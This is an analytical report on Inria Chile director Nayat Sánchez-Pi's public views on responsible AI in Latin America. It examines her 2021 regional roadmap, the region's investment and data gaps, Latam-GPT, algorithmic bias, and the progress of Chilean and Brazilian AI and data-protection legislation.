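# Nayat Sánchez-Pi's public statements on responsible and trustworthy AI in Latin America

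## Who Nayat Sánchez-Pi is and where her views are recorded

Nayat Sánchez-Pi is a Cuban-born computer scientist who directs Inria Chile, the Santiago centre of Inria, France's national institute for digital science and technology. She also heads the Franco-Chilean Binational Center on Artificial Intelligence. France and Chile agreed in November 2024 to create it, with Inria Chile as its operator (Inria Chile, 2024). In interviews, talks and a co-written position paper, she has argued that artificial intelligence (AI) could help Latin America develop but could also deepen the region's inequalities, and that those who build it there should do so responsibly.

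She studied computer science at the University of Havana and earned a doctorate in AI at Carlos III University of Madrid, which gave her its extraordinary doctoral award. According to *Nayat Sanchez-Pi*, Inria Chile's official biography of her, she taught in Madrid from 2005 to 2012 and went to Brazil for postdoctoral research in 2011. From 2012 to 2015 she was scientific director of an institute for logic and the philosophy of science in Rio de Janeiro, where she led engineering projects for the oil company Petrobras. She then became an associate professor at the State University of Rio de Janeiro, founded a research group on AI and optimisation there, and joined an Inria team near Paris as a senior researcher. Inria's chief executive appointed her to run Inria Chile on 1 September 2018.

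### Inria Chile, its money and its neighbour

Inria is a French public research institute. Its Chilean centre, Inria Chile, opened in 2012 and remains the only one outside France. The initiative came from Chile, where Corfo, the state's economic development agency, had a programme to attract foreign centres of excellence, and nine Chilean universities backed Inria's arrival. Thierry de Saint Pierre, a former Corfo official, recalls in the centre's tenth-anniversary book, *Inria, una década en Chile* (2022), that the state told these centres to transfer technology to companies in key sectors. Inria Chile has since worked on mining safety, observatory software, frost forecasts for vineyards and the monitoring of Santiago's buses. A Senate commission also called it into the expert group whose paper prompted Chile's national AI policy of 2021.

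Corfo supported the centre until 2021, when Chile's National Agency for Research and Development (ANID), part of the science ministry, took over. Inria Chile's web page about its partners still names Corfo as the supporter, and it gives the number of main partner universities as eight but lists nine. These errors are harmless, but much of the public information about Sánchez-Pi comes from the same website.

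Total investment over the first ten years was €31 million, according to the anniversary book. Inria accounted for 60% of it, the Chilean state for 31%, and the universities for 9% through contributions in kind. Only 30% of Inria's share, about €5.6 million, was direct French funding in Chile, compared with about €9.6 million from the Chilean state. Another 53% of Inria's share paid for related work in France, and the remaining 17% was income the Chilean centre earned itself. Just over half of that income, about €1.7 million, came from contracts with industry, so companies mattered much less to the centre's finances than the two governments did.

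Inria Chile is easy to confuse with CENIA, Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence. Sánchez-Pi speaks for Inria Chile and the Binational Center, so CENIA's projects are not evidence of her views. CENIA is a purely Chilean body that began in 2021 under the science ministry, according to *National AI Research Center*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. It is one of ANID's "basal" centres and says it has more than 150 professionals on staff. RedCLARA's *Álvaro Soto, CENIA* introduces its director and traces its origin to the national AI policy. CENIA compiles the Latin American AI Index with the UN's economic commission for the region. *Chile lidera por cuarta vez el Índice Latinoamericano de IA* (Nogales, 2026) reports that Chile came first for the fourth time in the 2026 edition, though it holds only 2.1% of the region's graphics processors, the chips on which most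 AI runs. Inria Chile and CENIA both receive money from ANID and may compete for it.

### Responsible AI and trustworthy AI

Responsible AI concerns how people and institutions behave, while trustworthy AI concerns the system itself, though people often use the terms interchangeably. AI is responsible when its makers and users take account of its effects on people and answer for them, from design to use. It is trustworthy when it has properties that justify relying on it, such as reliability, robustness, security and transparency, and someone can check those properties.

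An imaginary ministry buys software to flag suspicious applications for a housing benefit. In engineers' tests on years of past cases, the software treats like cases alike, resists tampering and gives a reason for every flag, and an outside auditor has confirmed all of this. The software is trustworthy for that task. But the ministry's use of it can still be irresponsible if no official ever had to justify screening the applicants rather than, say, the landlords who end up with the money, if nobody asked how a family pays its rent during the three months it takes to clear a false flag, and if the family has no one to complain to. It is just as possible for a conscientious ministry, with a named official and a working appeals office, to buy a model that breaks down on applications from rural districts.

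Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, argues that AI is not inevitable and reflects deliberate choices about what people build and who benefits. She made this argument on a podcast from the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York. On that view, a good test score is not enough to decide whether a system should exist.

The working group on AI in Latin America that Sánchez-Pi chaired in 2021 drew a similar distinction, though loosely. Its slides, *AI in Latin America*, by Baeza, Bicharra García and colleagues, include a diagram of obstacles and remedies. The diagram lists "responsible AI" with biases and ethics, under the growing misuse of the technology, and puts the verification of AI systems in a different box, among the technical problems of "better and safer AI". It defines neither term. Another slide lists the challenges of achieving responsible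 AI in Brazil: long-term funding for research centres, investment by companies, the retention of young scientists and, last, the need to avoid a "cowboy-style approach to modelling". The first three concern money and staff. A Brazilian colleague presumably wrote that slide, but it shows how "responsible AI" can become just a label for a well-funded research sector.

### What survives of her statements

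Spanish-language searches of the web and news find only one piece of prose signed by Sánchez-Pi alone, a one-page editorial in the anniversary book. In it she thanks partners, lists the sectors in which the centre has worked and hopes for a Chilean digital society that is built on trust and innovation and serves people. She does not mention artificial intelligence. The searches find no opinion articles under her name from 2026 or earlier. She may well have signed articles in French or Portuguese, since she works for a French institute and spent years at Brazilian universities.

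Her fullest published interview, AIhub's *Interview with Nayat Sánchez-Pi* (2021), is in English and dates from May 2021. In it she talks at length about OcéanIA, a project she leads that applies AI to plankton, the oceans and the climate, and says she has always looked for ways to give her research "a direct impact on the real world". A recording of her December 2020 talk at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, is also public, as are the slides, *OcéanIA* (Sánchez Pi, 2020). These are good sources for how she thinks as a scientist, but they do not deal with regulation or Latin America's place in the AI industry, which matter more to this report.

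Her longest text on Latin America is *A Roadmap for AI in Latin America* (Sanchez-Pi, Martí and colleagues, 2021), a six-author position paper on how the region could narrow its gap in AI. It was written for a side event at the Paris summit of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a body through which governments and experts work together on AI. Inria Chile calls her the lead author, and she chaired the group behind the paper. Four of her five co-authors worked outside Inria Chile, in Brazil, Mexico, Spain, the United States and Chile, and the paper doesn't show who wrote which passage. She and her co-authors call it a "live document" and admit that it is incomplete, and the section on Brazil still has a sentence in which the number of research groups grows "from X to Y". Her name on the paper is fair evidence that she accepted its general argument, but weak evidence for her view on any single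 sentence, especially on the details of Brazilian politics.

The same Inria Chile page has two direct quotations from her, one about the roadmap and one from an interview in GPAI's summit magazine. In the second, she warns that AI could worsen inequality where people lack access to digital technology. Both are short, but they are attributed to her alone, so they are more useful on this point than the paper.

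Her Chilean broadcasts survive mostly as English summaries by her institute, each with a quotation or two:

- Radio Duna, on "green AI", in an item that Inria Chile dates to 23 July 2021. The notice, Inria Chile's *Radio Duna*, links to the complete interview in Spanish.
- Radio Infinita, 3 November 2021, on climate change and an ocean-themed hackathon. Inria Chile describes the programme as one for entrepreneurs.
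- T13 Radio, in a podcast of 24 January 2022 on the state of AI in Latin America, the broadcast closest to the subject of responsible AI in the region, summarised by Inria Chile.
- CNN Chile, on technology and climate change. Inria Chile gives no broadcast date, only the date of the page's last change, 30 May 2023.

The English in these sources needs to be read with care. In the T13 summary, the situation of AI in the region "has several edges", almost certainly a literal translation of a Spanish idiom for a question with several sides. She also appears to call Latin America "undeveloped", where a Spanish speaker would more likely have said "underdeveloped", which is milder and more usual. One of the two T13 quotations has a gap in the middle. The CNN page is worse because it gives two versions of the same forecast. In the headline, half of electricity use will go to digital technologies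 by 2030, but in the text it is almost half of the world's "electrical technology use", a phrase with no clear meaning. Any error in the exact figure might be the translator's rather than hers.

Translation does not always distort her statements. For the launch of the Binational Center in February 2025, Inria Chile published her statement in both Spanish (Inria Chile, 2025) and English (Inria Chile, 2025), and the two versions match closely. Her "IA responsable y ética para el bien común" becomes "responsible and ethical AI for the common good". The quotation is reliable, but it comes from a press release, and in it she declares an intention without explaining what the words would require.

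Sánchez-Pi's panels and speeches are the least documented of her public statements. In March 2023 she spoke at Khipu, the Latin American AI meeting, held that year in Montevideo. Mediabanco published a report, credited to the communications agency Extend, that includes one sentence from her in Spanish about making OcéanIA's findings intelligible to scientists and policymakers. She also joined a round table there on machine-learning education, but the report includes no quotations from it. The report also covers the Montevideo Declaration, in which more than 100 specialists called for AI policy that protects the common good. It does not name her among the signatories, and her attendance at the meeting does not show that she signed.

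Sources from 2025 place Sánchez-Pi at several events but record little of what she said. Inria Chile's *Paris AI Action Summit* lists her on the launch panel for the Binational Center, and ENS-PSL's *Nayat Sánchez-Pi* announces her at an hour-long session in Paris on "public interest AI". Inria Chile's *Astronomy Industry Day* summarizes her October talk to the astronomy industry. The only text from an April conference in Singapore is her participant biography, SCAI's *Nayat Sanchez-Pi* (2025).

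### How her post and her expert roles bear on the reading

Sánchez-Pi speaks as the head of Inria Chile, a centre that has to find partners and money. The science ministry and ANID, the agency that supports her centre, organised the October 2025 industry event where she presented the Binational Center as a bridge for technology transfer. Since 2021 she has also sat on the board of ACTI, the trade association of Chile's information technology companies. She may well be right that Latin America needs more investment in research, more computing power and closer ties between laboratories and firms, but Inria Chile stands to gain from all three. It also stands to gain from her warnings about AI's energy use, since greener AI is one of its lines of research. These interests don't make her claims false, but the claims need support from people with less at stake. Her silence about a particular ministry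 or company proves little, because a director in her position has ordinary reasons for tact.

Biographies also differ on her expert roles. One published by the UN lists her as a member of expert groups at the World Economic Forum, GPAI and a global commission on military AI, and adds that she "works with UNESCO", the UN's agency for education, science and culture. The biography from HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, lists her as a member at UNESCO and the World Economic Forum and as a collaborator with GPAI. Both present responsible AI as central to her work. Inria Chile's official biography does not mention it among her research interests, and neither does Khipu's *Nayat Sanchez-Pi*, written for an audience of researchers. The term seems to describe her policy work more than her scientific specialism.

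Her membership shows that an organisation wanted her expertise, or wanted a member from Latin America or Inria. Such bodies usually publish joint texts after long compromise, so a member may have argued against a passage that an outsider later attributes to her. The biographies record that she took part, but not what she proposed or opposed.

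## Latin America's AI gap and its reliance on imported systems

Sánchez-Pi's fullest account of why Latin America lags in AI is the roadmap she co-wrote for the GPAI summit in November 2021. She and her co-authors doubted that governments would soon increase support for AI and expected the COVID-19 pandemic to make matters worse, so they asked what researchers could do from the bottom up with the means they had. They named six obstacles: public distrust of AI, too few trained practitioners, misuse, poor or inaccessible data, costly software and hardware, and reluctance to take risks on innovation.

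She made a shorter version of the case on her own in January 2022, on T13 Radio's podcast *Después de Mañana*. In the English version from her institute, Inria Chile, she calls the region's development "unequal". She said Latin America has important applications and "a lot of talent" but is "far from exploiting our possibilities" compared with the world's main centres. She wanted the region to focus on access to talent, opportunities and the best infrastructure. The podcast's complaint that companies invest too little and governments provide too little core funding is available only in the institute's paraphrase.

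### The argument and its first premise

The roadmap's argument runs roughly as follows, though it does not connect the steps itself. AI now separates rich countries from poor ones, and Latin America invests little in it. Models that companies train elsewhere fit local data badly and carry the moral choices of the societies they come from. The region should therefore build AI, or at least adapt it, for itself. This conclusion goes a little beyond the text. On moral choices, Sánchez-Pi and her co-authors ask only that people evaluate foreign systems for the values built into them, and a country could do that and still buy them.

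They give no data for the first premise. They write that AI "is the technology differentiating countries" and that it could either lift the region out of underdevelopment or widen the disparities. The region's economic trouble predates today's AI. Soto, Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025*, put average growth at 1% a year between 2015 and 2024, lower than in the "lost decade" of the 1980s. In December 2026 ECLAC, the UN's regional economic commission, warned that Latin America was missing the chance to use AI to escape its low-productivity trap, according to Jornal de Brasília's *América Latina perde a chance de usar IA para superar armadilha* (2026).

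Latin America accounts for 14% of the world's visits to AI websites, more than its share of internet users, according to ECLAC's *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index ILIA 2025* (2025). Companies have been much slower to adopt AI, especially small ones. The index's latest estimates, reported in Canal-AR's *ILIA 2026*, are that 27.6% of large firms use AI, compared with 12.8% of medium-sized firms and 6.8% of small ones.

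These figures matter because the argument depends on where the benefits of AI come from. If they come mostly from using it, a country can import it, as many countries import tractors, and concentrate on getting small firms to adopt it. A case for building AI at home has to show that the profits go mainly to the makers, that the imports work badly, or that the buyer loses control over something important. José Manuel Salazar-Xirinachs, ECLAC's executive secretary, leans towards the first of these arguments. At the launch of the 2026 index, he said that access to tools was not enough and that the region had to create and capture more of the value (Belaich, 2026, *Chile, Brasil y Uruguay lideran la región en inteligencia artificial*).

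### Investment and national strategies

According to the roadmap, less than 0.5% of private investment goes to AI development. It gives no source and does not specify whether this is a share of Latin America's own investment or the region's share of the world's. The roadmap also reports, again without a source, that the region had about 260 AI companies in 2018 and 490 in 2020. It calls this more than double, but the increase is 1.9 times. Another passage says that 58% of companies in one country were investing in AI in 2020, compared with a regional average of 73%, but does not name the country. Neither percentage can describe companies in general if only about a quarter of large firms use AI six years later.

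Latin America does receive little AI investment for its size, even though some of the figures used to show this are flawed. Soto and colleagues found that the 19 countries in the 2025 index received 1.12% of global AI investment, although the region produces 6.6% of the world's output. That is about a sixth of what its share of output would predict, though the foreword to the same document cites an ECLAC study that puts it at a quarter. The 1.12% may not measure the same thing as the roadmap's 0.5%, so the two figures don't show that the region's share has doubled. In the first half of 2026, investment in startups of all kinds more than doubled worldwide because of the AI boom but fell by 30% in Latin America, according to La República's *Los startups en el mundo se dispara más de 100%* (2026).

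The index is a better source than the roadmap for such numbers, but CENIA, which helps compile it, would gain if governments spent more on AI. ECLAC's *ILIA 2025* (2025) thanks staff at Google and Amazon Web Services, which both sell AI services in the region, for an "essential role" in keeping the index going. It also thanks a Carlos Coello, presumably the roadmap's Mexican co-author, for serving on the advisory committee.

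The roadmap compares the AI strategies of seven countries, several of which are still drafts, and finds that only one includes a budget.

| Country | Date | Pages | Status in the roadmap | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | December 2019 | 242 | Never published, after a change of government | None |
| Brazil | June 2021 | 52 | Official | None |
| Chile | October 2021 | 78 | Assessed from a December 2020 draft | None |
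| Colombia | November 2019 | 63 | Official; also covers digital transformation | $31.6 million |
| Mexico | September 2020 | 143 | Agenda written by a citizens' coalition | None |
| Peru | May 2021 | 88 | Draft for consultation | None |
| Uruguay | January 2020 | 16 | Draft; covers almost only the state's own use of AI | None |

Colombia's five-year plan had a budget that averaged a little over $6 million a year. Sánchez-Pi and colleagues suggest that "massive governmental investment" may explain why Brazil had 42% of the region's AI companies, but they also note that Brazil's strategy had no financing and that its government had just announced a 90% cut in research investment.

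Five years later, 85% of the region's countries have a strategy, but only Brazil and Colombia have budgets for theirs, according to TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026). The 2025 edition counted strategies in only nine of 19 countries, so the 2026 edition probably uses a looser definition. Either way, the roadmap's criticism of unfunded plans has remained more accurate than the rest of its survey of the region.

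Computing power is even more concentrated than money. Brazil has 87.7% of the region's graphics processors and 92% of its processing capacity. Canal-AR reports that, according to the index, Germany, Spain, Estonia, Portugal and Singapore have on average about 29 times as many of these processors per million people as the region does. TeleSemana gives the same figure for Germany compared with Brazil, so it is safer to treat it as a rough indication of scale than as an exact ratio.

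### Do imported models fit?

The roadmap's third premise is based on how most AI models were trained in 2021, with thousands of examples that people had labelled by hand. A model for spotting grey mould in a Chilean blueberry orchard, one of the roadmap's proposed uses, would need many photographs of Chilean blueberries with and without the mould. Such collections are expensive and often do not exist. Sánchez-Pi and her co-authors concluded that recent models pre-trained on huge data sets elsewhere were "generally not directly usable" in the region.

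The roadmap proposes transfer learning, which retrains a model built for one task on a small amount of data for another, and active learning, in which the system selects the examples most worth labelling. Both reduce the need for local labelled data, but transfer learning requires an existing model, which will often be foreign. The roadmap therefore makes a stronger case for adapting imported AI than for replacing it.

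The premise is out of date for everyday language, because general-purpose chatbots now answer in Spanish and Portuguese without local retraining. In 2025, leading models scored within a few points of their English results in both languages on OpenAI's translated version of a standard general-knowledge exam. But the original exam is American, so a good score in Spanish is better evidence of command of the language than of knowledge of local subjects such as Peruvian land law. OpenAI's translations cover 14 languages, none of them indigenous to the Americas. Models have far less text to learn from in Quechua or Mapudungun than in Spanish, so the roadmap's point about small data still applies to those languages.

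The roadmap illustrates its fourth premise, which concerns values, with the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which visitors chose whom a driverless car should hit when it could not avoid hitting someone. According to the roadmap, France would spare children over the elderly, while Japan and China "would prefer the other way around". That overstates the result. Awad and colleagues, who published the experiment in *Nature* in 2018, found that the preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries that included Japan and China, but did not find that these countries preferred to spare the old.

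The original study also fits poorly with a Latin American argument against imports, because most of Latin America fell into the same broad group as France when Awad and colleagues sorted countries by their answers. On this one measure, a car with French preferences would suit Chileans better than a reader of the roadmap would expect. The experiment recorded volunteers' choices on a website, so it is evidence that societies differ, but not that any carmaker builds its own country's preferences into its cars.

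Decisions that software already makes, such as who gets a loan, would support the premise better. A bank that buys a foreign credit model also adopts someone else's judgment about which mistakes are tolerable. But the roadmap itself points out that machine learning absorbs the moral values recorded in its data. A credit model trained in São Paulo on Brazilian lending records would learn Brazilian prejudices, so building systems at home changes whose values go into them but doesn't make those values better.

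### Latam-GPT

The region's most prominent attempt to build its own model is Latam-GPT, a language model whose development CENIA led. Chile and 15 other countries presented it on 10 February 2026, according to Latin America Reports' *Latam GPT* (2026). It is open source and aims to make the region less dependent on American and Chinese technology and to correct cultural biases in existing systems, according to IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* (2026). *Latin America now has its first artificial intelligence model* (2026), from Chile's promotional website Marca Chile, traces the project to the region's weak cultural and linguistic representation in current AI.

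The launch proved that institutions in many countries can pool data and produce a model together, but not that the model is more accurate about the region than its foreign competitors. Showing that would require putting the same questions about Latin American law, history and speech to all of them, and searches turn up no such comparison.

Latam-GPT is also only partly independent. The Chilean weekly Semanario Local says that the model builds on external technology and that much of Chile's AI infrastructure depends on companies such as Amazon Web Services, Meta and OpenAI. A local weekly is weak evidence for a technical claim, but the general pattern is plausible given how few of the region's graphics processors Chile has. According to TeleSemana, Latam-GPT's developers obtained texts through agreements with the institutions that held them, which gave them permission but restricted the scale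 of the training. Many countries have no specific rules on text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, and the 2026 index lists this as an obstacle to training models locally.

### Too few specialists

According to the roadmap, most AI projects work like a consultancy. A scarce and expensive specialist works with people who know the field, such as fruit growers or hospital managers, so the number of specialists limits the number of projects. For example, a country with 100 specialists who can each handle two projects can run 200 projects, and training ten more specialists adds only 20.

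Sánchez-Pi and colleagues thought more training was obviously necessary but unlikely to happen, so they proposed automating the specialists' work instead. AutoML software would choose and tune the model. Other tools would explain the result in terms the fruit grower could check, and formal verification would use mathematical proof to establish that the system behaves consistently. They also proposed a shared platform where clients with little technical knowledge could apply AI and pay with part of the revenue it brought them.

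If automation let each specialist handle ten projects, the same 100 people could run 1,000. The roadmap calls this "exponential", which is too strong, because the total is still the number of specialists multiplied by the projects each can manage. Work that is hard to automate also limits the gain. If specialists spend half their time finding out what a hospital needs and persuading its staff to use the result, software that did the other half instantly would only double the total, from 200 to 400.

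The pessimism about training now looks excessive. All 20 countries in the 2026 index have master's programmes in AI and 14 have doctorates, according to TeleSemana, compared with doctorates in only eight of 19 countries in the previous edition. Advanced specialists remain scarce. In the 2025 index, scores for basic AI literacy were about four times as high as those for advanced specialist talent, and Soto and colleagues warned that specialists were leaving faster. Argentina has done better than most. It was losing people with AI skills in 2022, but by 2025 it gained about as many as it lost, Canal-AR reports.

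AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now meet much of the roadmap's goal for automation and do a good deal more. They can clean data, write code, and train and test a model. This eases the shortage of skilled staff, since a Chilean hospital with one good engineer can attempt projects that would have needed a team in 2021. But the strongest agents run on American models, so a hospital that rents one over the internet becomes more dependent on a foreign company's prices and terms of service, and may have to send patient data abroad.

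Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish models that anyone can download and run on their own machines. A hospital that has downloaded a model can keep its data in the building, and the supplier cannot switch off its copy, though the hospital would still depend on foreign developers for the next version. Running a model takes much less computing power than training one. Raúl Katz, a telecommunications economist who spoke at the launch of the 2026 index, judged that the region has enough capacity to run the AI it is likely to need until about 2030, according to TeleSemana. If he is right, the region's shortage of processors is a much bigger problem for training new models than for using existing ones.

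### Data sovereignty and dependence

Data sovereignty is the power of a country or community to decide how data about it are stored, used and shared. Data availability, by contrast, depends on whether the data exist, are good enough and can be obtained. An indigenous community that records its elders and keeps the recordings to itself has sovereignty over them, but researchers can't use them. If a city's traffic records sit on a foreign company's servers, open to anyone on that company's terms, the data are available but the city has little control over them.

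The roadmap focuses on data availability. It describes the region's data as missing, poor or inaccessible, and proposes a curated hub that would be an asset "for the research community globally". It calls for access policies but does not address whether a community could refuse access. Four years later, ECLAC similarly concluded that the region produces large volumes of data, but that much of it is not available for building AI.

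The two goals can conflict. Broader rights to mine texts would have given Latam-GPT's developers more text to train on, but could also have let them, or a company in California, use a community's texts without its permission.

Sánchez-Pi's recorded statements on Latin America's AI gap concern talent, infrastructure and investment. Neither the roadmap nor the T13 summary contains the word "sovereignty" or the common warning that the region could end up as a mere consumer of AI. ECLAC does give that warning, saying that without specialists the region "risks remaining a consumer of AI". Fernando Schapachnik, a computer scientist at the University of Buenos Aires, explained the Montevideo Declaration in similar terms in El Dipló's *Automatización y dependencia*, writing that its supporters did not want the region to supply only consumers and cheap labour. Sánchez-Pi may well agree with both.

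Others in the region focus first on power. In *What Does AI Sovereignty Mean for Latin America?*, Levy Daniel (2026) links the new interest in sovereignty to the speed of technology companies based mainly in the United States and China. In *A propósito de las cruzadas tecnológicas en América Latina*, Malacalza (2025) sees the rivalry between those two countries as a threat to the region's technological autonomy and its democracies. Speakers at LACIGF, a regional internet governance forum, discussed "digital colonialism" and data extraction. The session report, *Geopolítica de la infraestructura digital*, recommends stronger public digital infrastructure and names Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, as a model.

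Paola Ricaurte, a media scholar at Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico, goes further in the Institute of Network Cultures' *Digital Tribulations 15* (2026) by criticising governments' own sovereignty projects. She says these projects often rely on American corporate infrastructure and conflict with the autonomy of indigenous peoples. She would rather see communities lead the development of technology.

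Ricaurte's objection also applies to the roadmap. Sánchez-Pi and her co-authors describe the gap mostly as a shortage of people, data, machines and money, although they also worry about how much technology companies know about people's preferences. Ricaurte is more concerned with who owns the machines and who decided to collect the data. If a government trained 1,000 new specialists and had them work on rented American servers, using records from villages that nobody had consulted, it would remove several of the roadmap's obstacles without addressing Ricaurte's concerns.

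## What she means by responsible AI: bias, regulation, trust and energy use

Sánchez-Pi gave her most direct account of what would make AI responsible at a regional forum on the ethics of AI in Santiago, where she spoke on a panel on 24 October 2023. More than 30 countries took part in the forum, which Chile's science ministry organised with UNESCO and CAF, the region's development bank. Inria Chile (2023) published a summary of her remarks that mixes paraphrase with quotation.

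Sánchez-Pi is paraphrased as saying that AI offers a chance to reduce inequality, promote inclusion and raise productivity, and that the task now is to govern it so that people use it responsibly. Governance, in this account, has to address algorithmic bias and oversee systems from design to deployment. She calls it "urgent to have a personal data law in Chile" and asks for a "moral project" to decide how people develop AI and for what purpose. She also recommends open science, open-source software and international collaboration to win back public trust.

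Few people in the region's policy debate would object to this. Gisselle Burbano, who heads UNESCO's work on AI ethics in Latin America, told SciDev.Net much the same after a ministerial summit in June 2026. She said AI can deepen or reduce the region's gaps, depending on how it is governed (*Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap*, 2026).

The forum summary does not explain how AI would reduce inequality. The 2021 roadmap suggests some ways, including faster public services and quicker, unbiased access to justice. But Sánchez-Pi and her co-authors call AI's effect on inequality "maybe the most difficult challenge", because wealth tends to go to the owners of the machines. They mention a universal basic income as a possible answer and warn that people may resist the taxes it would need. Her claim about inclusion is best read as describing what governments could do with AI, since neither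 text shows that AI will increase inclusion on its own.

### How bias spreads

In the roadmap, Sánchez-Pi and her co-authors trace bias to the prejudices in a system's training data. They write that AI can amplify biases and errors and spread the harm to millions of people, even when nobody intends it. Lending software can apply a prejudice to every applicant in the country, while a loan officer with the same prejudice harms the applicants at one branch.

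Research on American hospitals supports the point about scale. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* on a program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Programs of this type covered about 200 million people a year. This one used each patient's predicted cost as a measure of illness. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the program rated Black patients as healthier than they were. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

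The same case complicates the roadmap's explanation. The program predicted costs accurately, and its spending records were not false. The designers' mistake was to predict cost instead of illness, and an auditor who checked only the accuracy of the data would have missed it. This is a good reason to begin oversight at the design stage, as Sánchez-Pi proposed in Santiago.

The roadmap calls for "safety guardrails, both regulatory and technological". It does not explain why both are needed, but the reason is fairly clear. A technical test can show that a program underrates Black patients, but hospitals may not run the test or act on the result unless a law requires them to. Such a law can only work if someone knows how to test for the fault.

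The roadmap gives an example of the law being enforced in São Paulo, where a judge fined a metro operator in May 2021 for using cameras near advertisements to count viewers and read their reactions. It credits Brazil's data protection law, which it says was approved in 2020, but Congress passed that law in 2018 and most of it took effect in 2020. A consumer group had already sued the operator in 2018, so the case is also evidence that older consumer law could apply to this kind of AI.

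### Two models with the same score

On the technical side, the roadmap proposes research on causal models, explainable AI, formal verification and underspecification. Underspecification occurs when training can yield several models that score equally well in tests but behave differently in use. The roadmap calls it a "cornerstone" problem that practitioners often neglect.

Suppose a hospital in Santiago trains two models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The models use the same code and training photographs, and differ only in the random numbers from which training started. Each gets 95% right on 1,000 photographs that the hospital kept back for testing. A rural clinic with an older camera then tries both, and the first model gets 93% right while the second gets 78%.

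The disease leaves several traces in a photograph. The first model might have learned to look for large spots of bleeding, which the old camera still records, and the second for fine texture, which the old camera blurs. In the hospital's photographs, both traces appear in nearly the same patients, so the test could not reveal this difference between the models.

Both models would have been approved if oversight had ended with development. One of them already works in the clinic, so the hospital only has to find out which. About 200 photographs from the clinic, with diagnoses confirmed by a doctor, would probably be enough, since the first model would make about 14 mistakes on them and the second about 44. If both models had fallen to 78%, the hospital would have needed rural photographs to retrain them.

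The roadmap obscures this slightly by saying that the competing models perform equally well "in the training dataset", which could describe a model that has merely memorised its examples. The passage closely follows a 2020 paper by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, who were referring to performance on data held back from training. Their finding is more worrying, because held-back data are the usual safeguard against memorisation. They found the problem in fields including medical imaging, language processing and the prediction of patients' risks from health records.

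The other three lines of research would each help the hospital to some extent. An explanation tool could mark the parts of a photograph that most influenced a diagnosis, and a doctor might then notice that the second model ignored the bleeding. But such tools can mislead, and doctors in a busy clinic may not check the marked areas. A causal model tries to represent cause and effect, in this case that diabetes damages blood vessels, which then bleed. It is less likely to depend on a quirk of the camera, but someone has to identify the causes correctly first.

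Formal verification could prove that no change in brightness below a set limit would alter a diagnosis. The proof would not cover blur unless an engineer had included it. Proofs also become much harder as models grow, and Sánchez-Pi and her co-authors acknowledge that testing and verifying machine-learning software remain open problems. The 200 photographs are the better purchase for a hospital with a limited budget.

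### What happened to the laws

Rodrigo Durán of CENIA, who sat on the same panel in Santiago, broadly agreed with Sánchez-Pi but was more wary of legislation. He said public officials tend to respond to distrust of AI with regulation, and "the legislator does not fully understand what he is regulating". But according to Inria Chile, he also thought good rules could reduce uncertainty and give AI social legitimacy, and he praised the European Union for building its AI Act on earlier legislation that Chile did not yet have.

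The Brazilian case gives some support to Durán's worry. The roadmap describes "law 21/2020" as a legal framework for AI that the federal legislature approved in March 2021, too quickly and with too little debate. Sánchez-Pi and her co-authors suspected that its drafters had misunderstood the idea of keeping a human in the loop, because some tasks are harmless and for others no human is available in time. They still thought a general law was an adequate start. But elsewhere in the roadmap they recommend that humans keep the final decision, without saying which tasks should be exempt.

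But 21/2020 was a bill that never became law. The Chamber of Deputies passed it in September 2021, not March, and sent it to the Senate. The roadmap also says it made developers and operators liable for any harm their systems caused, but the Chamber's text made liability depend on fault in most cases. The Senate considered it with a broader bill, 2338/2023, which sorts AI systems by risk, and passed the broader bill in December 2024. A special committee in the Chamber began work on that bill in 2025. Searches turn up no record of a final vote there.

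Chile passed the data law that Sánchez-Pi wanted in December 2024. The country already had a data protection statute from 1999 but no dedicated authority to enforce it, and she said in 2023 that "we are working with GDPR", the European Union's data protection regulation. The new law, Law 21.719, created an agency and gave people rights over automated decisions, including the right to ask for human intervention. It was to take effect on 1 December 2026.

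The agency should have been running by 1 June 2026. *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales* (Marusic, 2026) reported that it still did not exist in August, and that associations of large companies wanted a delay because they did not know how it would apply the law. In October a Senate committee backed a one-year postponement that left the law's main duties unchanged (Senado de Chile, *Protección de datos personales*, 2026). Congress settled on 15 October 2027 as the new start date (24 Horas, *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen*, 2026). The Chamber approved the postponement in November, leaving it ready to become law, and the bill also brings forward the appointment of the agency's council (El Mostrador, *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales*, 2026). On that timetable the law will take effect almost exactly four years after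 Sánchez-Pi called it urgent.

A data law will not remove bias by itself, and it can make bias harder to find. To check whether a credit model treats Mapuche applicants fairly, an auditor has to know which applicants are Mapuche, and data laws restrict the use of this kind of information. Chile's new agency could help by explaining when an auditor may use it.

Rules written specifically for AI are less settled. The Chilean bill now in the Senate follows the European model and sets four levels of risk, from unacceptable to no evident risk. According to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* (2026), it would ban social scoring and harmful manipulation, and impose stricter duties on systems used in education, employment, health and public order. Fines could reach 20,000 Chilean monthly tax units, about $1.4 million. A Senate committee unanimously approved the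 bill in general terms in November 2026 and set a provisional deadline of 4 December for amendments.

President José Antonio Kast's government wants a different law. His science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called the bill she inherited "incongruous" and preferred the approach of the United States or Singapore, according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). By October she was preparing a more flexible text without risk categories, according to Cooperativa.cl's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026).

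The government filed its replacement for the AI bill on 4 December. Olmos and Rivera (2026) reported in *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA* that it would let people develop and use AI without prior authorisation and would leave penalties to other laws. Experts had already warned that it would be hard to cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected, according to Corvalán (2026) in *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley*.

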